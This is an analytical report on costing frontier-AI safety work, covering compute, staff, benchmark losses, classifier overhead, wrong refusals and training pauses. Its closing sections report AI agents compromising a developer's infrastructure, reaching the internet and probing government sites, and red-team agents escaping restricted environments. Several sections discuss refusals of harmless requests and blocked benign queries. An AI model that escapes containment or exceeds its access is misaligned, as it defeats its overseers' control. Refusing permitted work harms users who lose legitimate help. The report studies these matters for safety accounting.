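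The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised, is the average of what an activity adds to the bill over every order in which the developer could have taken the activities on. Safety adds 50 if it comes first and 20 if the model is already there, so its Shapley value is 35. The Shapley values of all the activities always add up to the total, whereas the incremental costs of safety (20) and of the model (100 − 50 = 50) add up to only 70, and the stand-alone costs add up to 130. A finance department that has to charge every dollar to some budget will therefore probably prefer the Shapley value. But no option would save the developer exactly 35, so the figure is a poor guide to whether the safety work is worth doing.

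Incremental costs can mislead too, if the estimator works them out one item at a time. Suppose two sets of safety tests share an environment that costs 10, and each set costs another 5 to run. Dropping either set saves 5, but dropping both saves 20. A manager who adds up the separate savings will conclude that the two sets cost 10 in total. The estimator should calculate a single cost for all the work the decision covers.

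Developers face the same problem when they measure their own compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This matches the incremental rule if the company would have run those jobs for capability alone, because safety then added no cost. The stand-alone rule would count all of that compute as safety work. If 6% of a developer's research compute serves safety alone and another 4% serves both purposes equally, the safety share is 6% under Anthropic's convention, 10% under the stand-alone rule, and 8% if the shared compute is split evenly.

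Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way for a different reason. They want a definition that laws or voluntary commitments could use to limit the compute companies use to make models more capable. Since companies would have an incentive to relabel this work, Westover and Sheffield would rather classify some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the limit. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both choices suit a limit on AI progress, but using the definition to measure safety spending would underestimate it and miss research that consists mostly of people thinking.

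Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job in a database with its GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and data, then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. Cost estimators could also use such a log, because an auditor can check how a sample of jobs was classified, which is hard to do with a manager's recollection. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method would be unreliable if companies tried to game it, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters for capabilities research, which takes 66% of compute in their example of a company under no restriction, but it would matter a great deal for safety work that takes only a few percent.

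### Pricing compute when it is scarce

An estimator can price a GPU-hour at what the developer pays for it, at what the market charges, or at what the hour would have earned in its best alternative use. When chips are plentiful, the three are close. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's own cost in 2024 at about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The hourly price of renting that chip for a year had fallen from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2. Epoch assumes that Anthropic paid less than the market rate because it signs multi-year contracts and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google.

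Chips have been in short supply in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's customers also want more than the company can serve. When Anthropic runs out of capacity, it buys compute on short-term contracts, which usually cost more per unit.

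The amount the developer pays for compute can then overstate or understate what the tests really cost. Several of Anthropic's large contracts oblige it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips, so cancelling tests would not reduce that bill. The tests cost almost nothing if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but far more than the rent if the tests displace paying customers. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs, or roughly $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. At that rate, a million GPU-hours that cost $1.95 million to rent would have earned about $11 million from customers. This estimate is rough because it combines a 2024 rental price with 2026 sales, and an additional customer may pay less than the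 average one.

The developer may not have to turn those customers away, however. If it can rent another million hours at short notice for $3 each, it can run the tests and serve the customers too, and the tests cost $3 million. The right price is therefore:

cost per GPU-hour = the smaller of the price of a replacement hour and the value of the use it displaces

This works only if the replacement chips arrive in time to serve current customers. Whether the developer can get them in time is another assumption about feasibility. In this example, the cost is $3 million if it can and $11 million if it can't.

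Outsiders will usually struggle to tell which other use of compute the tests displace. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and notes that the company does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and customers. Most of the compute goes to training and research. If Anthropic divides it sensibly, the last hour of compute used for research should be worth about as much to the company as the last hour used to serve customers, but nobody outside can verify this. The value of compute also changes quickly. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so by this crude average, diverting a dollar of compute to tests meant giving up about five times as much revenue as it had 15 months earlier.

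### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new alignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

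Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the promised compute would have shrunk as a share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's disclosures that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Twenty percent of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of 1.9. This comparison is rough, since "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A percentage pledge means little unless the reader knows what total it refers to and whether that total grows.

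Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees AI agents, and where its compute goes. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. For the part of this research and development that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Safety here included alignment research, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) adds that the sample ran from 13 to 20 July.

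Anthropic calls the figures conservative, which is fair given how it treats compute that serves both purposes. But one week is a small sample, and a large training run that started or stopped that week would change the safety share even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that compute is also an incomplete measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on machines. Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company, which would make later figures easier to trust.

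Counting only the staff who review an AI monitor's findings can leave out most of its cost. Business Today reports that in August, Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 decisions. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. If each case took two hours, the reviews would occupy two or three people. Most of the cost must therefore come from the compute for the screening and the engineers who maintain the system, but Business Today gives no figure for either.

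Figures for staff are scarcer than figures for compute. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, nearly 3% of the roughly 5,300 employees that Zvi says it had at the end of September. Assuming each engineer costs $600,000 a year in pay, shares and overheads, the move costs about $90 million a year. Using the revenue per employee that Zvi cites, $6.6 million, would give $990 million, but sales don't fall in proportion when engineers change jobs, because the company still receives revenue from the models they have already built. The opportunity cost depends on what these engineers would otherwise have built. Part of the work also belongs in the baseline, since customers pay for reliability and privacy.

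The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus did not disclose spending on safety research. The draft acknowledged that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it are unclear. Zvi thinks Anthropic wants to look like a normal company, and so plays down in the filing its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the company has reasons to describe the same work as safety to regulators and as product development to shareholders. An estimator who relies on stated costs should therefore check which audience the figure was for.

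Comparing developers also requires using the same denominator for each. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of models it released. A hypothetical $200 million of safety compute would have equaled 4% of the spending on research compute or 40% of the spending on those final runs, and a developer could accurately report either figure.

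### An estimate for Anthropic in 2025

Without a published total, an outsider can start from overall spending and assume a share for safety. Epoch AI compiled a breakdown for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports. Revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion imply expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch treated the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as research compute, and used a reported gross margin of 40% to derive $2.7 billion for serving customers (inference). It listed the remaining $2.9 billion under staff, but that figure includes everything from salaries to office rent because Epoch could not separate staff from other expenses.

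The safety shares below are assumptions. They correspond to progressively wider ideas of what safety work is, applied to the same spending.

| What counts as safety | Assumed share of the $2.9bn | Assumed share of the $4.1bn | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 5% | 2% | $227 million |
| The above, plus evaluations and safeguards | 10% | 6% | $536 million |
| The above, plus security and teams that handle misuse | 20% | 10% | $990 million |

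The estimate ranges from roughly $230 million to $990 million. The spending figures are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the assumed shares, with $435 million due to the staff share and $328 million to the compute share. The table leaves out monitors that run on customers' requests, which would add $27 million for every 1% of inference compute they use. It also doesn't subtract what Anthropic would have spent anyway, including much of its security spending. The widest definition is therefore a better guide to the company's total spending than to the extra amount it spent for safety.

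Better accounts would narrow the range only a little. Epoch has separate staff costs for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their share listings. Staff made up 36% of MiniMax's spending outside compute and 60% of Z.ai's. If Anthropic's proportion lay between theirs, its staff would have cost $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion, and the estimate for safety would run from about $130 million to $760 million. Both companies are too small to be a good guide to Anthropic, but the comparison suggests that applying a staff share to the whole $2.9 billion gives an estimate that is too high.

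Newer figures raise the estimate. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* cites the draft prospectus for total operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. That leaves $5.32 billion for everything else, nearly twice Epoch's residual. If research took the same share of compute as in Epoch's breakdown, the middle row of the table rises from $536 million to about $800 million, and the full range becomes $350 million to $1.5 billion. These higher figures also need caution, because the $5.32 billion probably includes marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models, which have little to do with safety staff. Updating the accounts raises the middle estimate by about half, but moving from the narrowest definition of safety to the widest still more than quadruples the estimated spending.

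Anthropic's own 6% figure provides a check on the compute part. Six percent of Epoch's $4.1 billion is $246 million for 2025, if the week in July 2026 was typical of the previous year. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that is about $360 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If about two-thirds of that went to research, as in the first half, safety compute at 6% would have cost about $400 million in three months.

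## Measuring lost performance and higher running costs

Counting staff hours and GPU-hours misses the ways a safety measure can make a model less useful or more expensive to run. Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, screening software uses compute on every request, and some customers get a refusal when they ask something harmless. Leike's performance tax covers most of these effects, and it can be far larger than the cost of the staff and GPU time. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The training took about 15 minutes on eight chips, which costs a few dollars, and lowered the model's average score on three reasoning tests by 7 points.

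### What a fair comparison needs

To measure such a loss, an estimator needs two versions of a model that differ only in the safety measure. Both should do the same tasks under the same conditions, several times over:

performance loss = average score without the measure − average score with it

Measurements should be repeated because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Training also involves random choices, so two rounds of the same safety training produce slightly different models. If the safety measure is a round of training, the model without it should get an equally long round on harmless material. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether the model got worse because it learned to be safe or because any extra training on a narrow set of examples disturbs what a model already knows.

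Published comparisons often don't measure how much each part of a safety method reduces performance or raises running costs. Retraining a model several times is expensive, and researchers who propose a new method usually want to show that it works as a whole. Outsiders can't run the comparison on most commercial models, because developers rarely release the version without safety training.

Huang and colleagues gave their model the same tests before and after safety training, but they report neither repeated runs nor a control trained on harmless examples. One test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the model solved 12 before the training and 9 after. The chance error in a score p on n questions is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 9 points for a score of 40% on 30 problems. The chance error in the difference between two such scores is about 12 points, so a fall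 of 10 points could easily be luck. Yet those three problems account for nearly half of the average loss, because the average gives all three tests equal weight. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the score fell by 4.2 points, but the chance error is about 2 points, so this is better evidence of a real loss.

Those results came from training on SafeChain, a set of examples in which the model reasons at length before refusing. In another set, DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same single line, and training on it lowered the average score by 31 points. That drop is too large to be chance, and it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it was built from. But DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop reasoning after one line as well as to refuse. A control with harmless questions and equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss comes from brevity. Without that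 control, the 31 points measure only the loss from training on this dataset, and the loss from making the model safe could be much smaller.

The estimator should also report how much safety improved in exchange for the lost performance. SafeChain cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8%, while DirectRefusal cut it to 0.8%. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on graduate-level science questions by 8 points, yet the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

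### Evidence from reasoning models

The early evidence came from models that did not reason at length. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax in 2021. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that InstructGPT had become worse at some question-answering and translation tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from later work that such remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

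Some newer methods nearly eliminate the loss in performance. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety examples and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculated the change that would most improve safety and the change that would most improve reasoning. When the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning.

| Study | Model and safety training | Average reasoning score | Safety result |
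|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 63.40 → 56.31 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 63.40 → 32.49 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, SAVeR² | 65.50 → 64.82 | Safety score 44.03 → 92.80 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, SAVeR² | 73.35 → 73.84 | Safety score 65.80 → 94.28 |

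The two studies used different tests, so their scores are not comparable. Sun and colleagues also ran five rival methods on the same starting models. These lowered scores by 2.0 to 5.6 points on the 7B model and by 0.8 to 9.0 points on the 14B model. The largest model they trained, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The small losses may understate the effect of the safety training, because the SAVeR² models also got reasoning practice that the original models did not. If the practice alone would have added 3 points and the safety training took away 3.7, the table would show a loss of only 0.7. In their derivation, Sun and colleagues compare each step with a step on reasoning problems alone, which is the right baseline, but their table of results compares the finished model with the original one. They also trained one version of the 7B model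 without the reasoning problems. It scored 2.2 points below the original on mathematics and 9.6 points below it on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Even with the reasoning problems, the programming score was 6 points lower, which is hard to see in the average because other scores rose.

Their definition of the tax causes a different problem. It counts a fall in the score as a tax and a rise as zero. This is harmless for a single result, but averaging many results produces a tax where there is none. If safety training has no effect and chance moves the score by 2 points in a typical run, the average "tax" is about 0.8 points. An estimator should average the gains and losses before counting any net gain as zero.

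*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a simpler change also preserves most of the reasoning ability. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Used with examples of refusals, it made models about as safe as full retraining did, and their scores on four reasoning benchmarks stayed close to the original. Huang and colleagues had retrained every weight, which may explain part of the loss they measured. They also suspected that examples resembling the model's own output do less damage. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which has the model write its own safety examples, is consistent with this and reports a favourable trade-off between safety and reasoning on two model families.

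There is no single figure for how much performance reasoning models lose to safety work. A loss of 7 points accurately measures what one method did to one model, but if the developer could have achieved the same safety with a method that loses only 1 point, the other 6 points come from using a poor method and shouldn't be counted as a cost of safety. Most of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the ones the leading companies sell, and the methods may work better or worse on those larger models.

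### Turning a lost point into compute

A finance director can't do much with a loss of one point on a test. One way to put it in a budget is to work out how much extra compute would win the point back. Over a limited range, test scores often rise by a roughly constant number of points, b, each time compute increases tenfold:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

To make good a loss of d points, the developer has to multiply compute by a factor m for which b × log₁₀(m) = d. This gives:

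m = 10^(d/b)

If b = 10 and d = 1, then m = 10^0.1 = 1.26, so the developer needs about 26% more compute. If the estimator measured b for training compute, this adds a one-time $26 million to a $100 million training run. If b was measured for the compute a model uses for reasoning about each answer, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on serving customers pays another $260 million every year. If the loss affects only tasks that use a tenth of that compute, only those tasks need extra reasoning, and the bill rises by 2.6%.

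The formula assumes that b comes from the same test and the same kind of model, that the safety measure lowers the score without changing b, and that more compute can restore the lost ability. It also requires a precise measurement of the loss. If the measured loss is 1 point, with a margin of error of 2 points either way, the true figure could be anything from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 3. With b = 10, the compute needed could then be anywhere from 21% less to twice as much.

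The conversion fails for large losses. With b = 10, the SafeChain result of 7.09 points implies about five times the compute, and the DirectRefusal result implies more than 1,200 times. No developer would buy that much compute when it could choose different safety training. The conversion also fails near a test's maximum score, where extra compute adds fewer points. For a model that has fallen from 92% to 88%, a b of 10 implies 2.5 times the compute, but if b has shrunk to 2 at that level, it implies 100 times. More compute also won't help if the model refuses a question it knows how to answer.

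Where possible, it is better to measure how much extra thinking time the safer model needs to match the old score than to use the formula. Even a good figure is only an upper limit on the cost, because the developer may accept the lower score. As with scarce compute, the cost is the smaller of the price of restoring the score and the value of the missing points to customers.

### The running cost of screening

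Some safeguards screen a model's conversations without changing the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller models that read requests and answers and block exchanges that appear to seek help with, for example, chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that these classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve customers and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% added compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving traffic in the first half of 2026. If all of that traffic had needed screening, the original classifiers would have added about $570 million and the successor about $24 million.

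Most of the saving comes from not using an expensive classifier on every conversation. If a cheap check costs c₁ and passes a share p of traffic to a classifier that costs c₂, then:

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a system in which the cheap check cost a third as much as the full classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the full classifier's. They then replaced the cheap check with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost fell to roughly 0.055. This matches the eightfold reduction they report.

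Both headline comparisons need qualifying. The new system would add 1% to the cost of running traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, but Anthropic measured the refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overhead is a ratio, so the same screening would add about 5% on a model that costs a fifth as much to run. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is also not a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of traffic in their tests. Against that baseline, the new system cut refusals by about a third, rather than the 87% Anthropic gives.

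Other developers publish less. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and acknowledges that this uses significant compute but gives no figure. OpenAI also has a safety model that reasons through a written policy. Running this model takes so much time and compute that OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which conversations it reads.

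### Which refusals are a cost

Suppose customers send a million requests, and the model refuses 300 that seek help with a weapon and 500 that are harmless. The number of answered requests falls by 800, but only the 500 harmless ones are lost output. The safeguard exists to stop the other 300, and counting them as a loss would make a safeguard look more expensive the better it worked. Unless the law forbids selling that kind of help, the developer loses the fees for those 300 requests, but society avoids harm that is presumably far greater than the lost fees.

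Refusing a request can leave useful work undone even when the request concerns something dangerous. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%. Screening sequences for toxins is safety work, so even refusing to assess a toxin left a useful job undone. Counting each refusal as a correct warning, instead of leaving refusals out, changed the share of toxins that a model appeared to catch by about a factor of ten.

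Some requests are both useful and dangerous. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and explains that Claude Fable 5, a model released in June, still doesn't answer professional questions in toxicology and virology. Refusing them is correct under Anthropic's policy, but it delays legitimate research, and the estimate should include that delay.

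Usage counts can also miss lost performance. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model can answer it instead, and the request still counts as answered. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns customers that statistics based on the model they requested will be wrong whenever this happens.

### Pricing a wrong refusal

For the customer, the cost of a wrong refusal depends mostly on what they can do next:

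cost = value of the refused answer − value of the best substitute + value of the time lost

Suppose a model refuses to give an answer worth $5, and the best substitute, from a weaker model, is worth $4. If the system switches to the weaker model automatically and the customer loses no time, the refusal costs $1. If the customer spends two minutes finding the substitute, and their time is worth $60 an hour, the refusal costs $3. If they spend the two minutes and find nothing, it costs $7.

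If one refusal in a thousand drives away a customer who would have brought in $500 of profit, that also adds $0.50 per refusal to the developer's estimate. A regulator would treat most of that $0.50, and any discounts, as transfers. According to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic doesn't charge for the text of a request that Fable 5 blocks before it starts to answer, and charges 10% of the usual price for the weaker model to read it. Both models still use compute to read the same text, and that compute is a resource cost even though it doesn't appear on the customer's bill.

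With a price per refusal, the two costs of the Constitutional Classifiers can go into the same units. Assume that a request costs one cent to serve, that every refusal counted is a wrong one, and that each costs $3. For a million requests:

| System | Extra compute | Wrong refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at 23.7% and 0.38% | $2,370 | 3,800 × $3 = $11,400 | $13,770 |
| Successor, at 1% and 0.05% | $100 | 500 × $3 = $1,500 | $1,600 |

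In both rows the refusals cost several times as much as the compute, although only the compute appears in the developer's accounts. But this result depends heavily on the refusal rate. If the original system refused only 0.073% of requests, its refusals cost $2,190, slightly less than its compute.

The same prices can help to choose between designs. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues uses much less compute than their earlier two-stage version but refuses 0.050% of requests, up from 0.036%. If the original overhead was 23.7%, switching to the final system saves about $576 of compute per million requests and adds 140 refusals. At $3 each, those refusals cost $420, so the switch is worthwhile. If each refusal cost more than about $4.10, the switch would be worthwhile only if the final system's better protection made up the difference.

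Developers sometimes choose to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the model blocked almost all questions about biology. Accepting these refusals allowed Anthropic to release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier.

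Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure. If each session had 20 requests and the safeguards triggered at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Some of those would be dangerous requests that the model was right to refuse, so an estimator needs to examine a sample of the blocked requests before estimating their cost.

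The rate also changes after launch. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. In August, it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Applying the launch rate to the whole first year would therefore overstate the lost performance in biology and might understate it in coding.

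## Costing delays, pauses and cancelled releases

Anthropic accepted wrong refusals on Fable 5 because the alternative was to release it weeks or months later. To judge whether that was a good bargain, a developer needs a price for the weeks. A delay can cost four things:

- **Idle or redirected resources.** Chips and staff stand idle or move to less valuable work.
- **Lost sales.** Customers buy from a rival or drop the project, and the developer never gets the money.
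- **Postponed sales.** Customers wait and pay later.
- **Late benefits.** Users go without whatever the new model would have been worth to them beyond its price.

### Lost and postponed sales

The usual estimate of lost revenue multiplies four numbers:

lost revenue = annual revenue × share that depends on the new model × (days of delay ÷ 365) × fraction of those sales lost for good

Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, 10% of which depends on the new model. If a 14-day delay loses all of those sales, it costs $40 billion × 0.10 × 14/365, or about $153 million. If half the customers wait until the release, the cost falls to $77 million, and if three-quarters wait, to $38 million. If everyone waits, the developer loses only the interest on money that arrives two weeks late, which at 10% a year is about $0.6 million.

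The 10% is hard to check. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. Using 80% in the formula would raise the cost to $1.2 billion, but that would overstate the cost of a two-week delay, because most of those customers would have kept using the previous model. The 80% is closer to an upper limit for a six-month delay.

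The share at risk probably grows as the old model falls behind. If it starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point a day, it averages 3.5% over 14 days and 7% over 28. The loss is $54 million for two weeks and $215 million for four, so doubling the delay quadruples the cost. Multiplying the cost of a one-week delay by the number of weeks will therefore underestimate the cost of a long delay.

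Whether a sale is lost or postponed depends partly on the customer. A bank that wants a model to rewrite its old software can start two weeks late and pay the same, but someone who needs a contract checked tonight can't wait. The estimate also depends on whether the estimator assumes that rivals will keep working during the pause. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release timelines. If both had paused, their customers would have had less reason to switch.

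Some customers do switch quickly. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of the combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so the chart probably exaggerates how many sales a delay would lose. It also shows customers coming back, so the loss from a delay need not last.

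### From revenue to profit

Lost revenue overstates lost profit because the developer avoids some costs when it sells less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and about 19 cents on partner fees and marketing. If a developer that spent the same shares of its revenue avoided all of these costs on its lost sales, losing $153 million of revenue would reduce its profit by about $101 million.

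The developer may not avoid all of these costs. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If the developer still has to pay for the chips and can't use them for anything else, the lost profit rises to about $124 million. Using the company's overall profit margin would give a much lower figure. Zvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, which would mean $17 million of profit on $153 million of revenue. But that margin also subtracts research and salaries, which the developer pays whether or not the model is late.

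During a pause, the bill for idle chips can be larger than the lost sales. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), one of Anthropic's computing contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or about $1.4 billion for two weeks. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it pauses, so in a pause it loses only the work the chips would have done. For research chips, the value of that work consists largely of future sales. An estimator who counts both the rent on idle research chips and the sales delayed by the pause therefore counts much of the same loss twice.

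### Society's loss

When a customer switches to a rival, the developer's loss is mostly the rival's gain. Suppose a new model is worth $120 to a customer, sells for $100 and costs $15 to serve. Because it is late, the customer buys a rival's model, which has the same price and serving cost but is worth $115 to them. The developer loses $85 of profit, the rival gains $85, and society loses only the $5 by which the customer is worse off.

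If there is no rival and the customer buys nothing, the developer still loses $85, but nobody else gains it, and the customer loses $20. Society loses $105, more than the developer does. At $100 a sale, the $153 million in lost revenue represents about 1.5 million sales, so society could lose $8 million if customers switch to a rival or $161 million if they buy nothing. A national government might also count profits that move to a foreign rival as a loss, though they are a transfer for the world as a whole.

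### OpenAI's August announcement

To compare the 2026 cases on one scale, we again assume that 10% of revenue depends on the delayed model and that all of those sales are lost. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in both September and November. Each day of delay then costs OpenAI $13.7 million in revenue.

On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier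 research" but gave no figure.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued, so OpenAI kept selling its existing models. Any lost sales would have come later, from delayed releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release, but it doesn't give the original release date. If the release slipped by the full 14 days, the formula gives $192 million. If OpenAI used the pause for tests it would have had to run before release anyway, the release slipped by less.

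OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The hold over the incident can't have begun before 20 July and was still in place on 18 August, so it lasted between 10 and 39 days. If a release slipped by as much, the delay would cost $137 million to $534 million. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI hasn't said which release it affected. Some of these days overlap with the two-week pause, so adding the two estimates would count those days twice.

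On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that Astra's allocation of chips for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of Astra's loss, which implies that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

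Redirected compute still has a cost if its new use is less valuable. Suppose work on other models is worth 70% as much as work on Astra. For every 100 units taken from Astra, 85 units lose 30% of their value and 15 lose all of it:

cost = 85 × 0.30 + 15 × 1 = 40.5 units

Treating all 100 units as idle would give more than double the true figure. But the 85% comes from a single week and doesn't apply to the pause that began in July, when compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Even then, most of the chips Astra did use went to testing safety and security improvements. Their cost belongs under direct spending on safety and shouldn't be counted again as a cost of delay.

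The pause also left OpenAI with a new running cost. The monitoring it expanded at the time uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the monitored inference. If OpenAI monitors $1 billion of inference a year, the monitoring costs about $200 million a year, slightly more than the formula gives for the two-week pause.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training again in September after an agent reached the internet from a training run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the pause just after OpenAI announced it on 25 September. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's later statement that it restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. At $13.7 million a day, the formula gives $151 million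 for 11 days. An outsider who counted from the announcement would have got six days and an estimate of $82 million.

Neither figure is a measured loss, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the pause delayed a release or what the affected staff and chips did in the meantime. Some of them were clearly working, because OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed.

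Outsiders benefited too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers then released corrected versions. OpenAI's revenue doesn't reflect that benefit, but a regulator should subtract its value from the cost of the pause.

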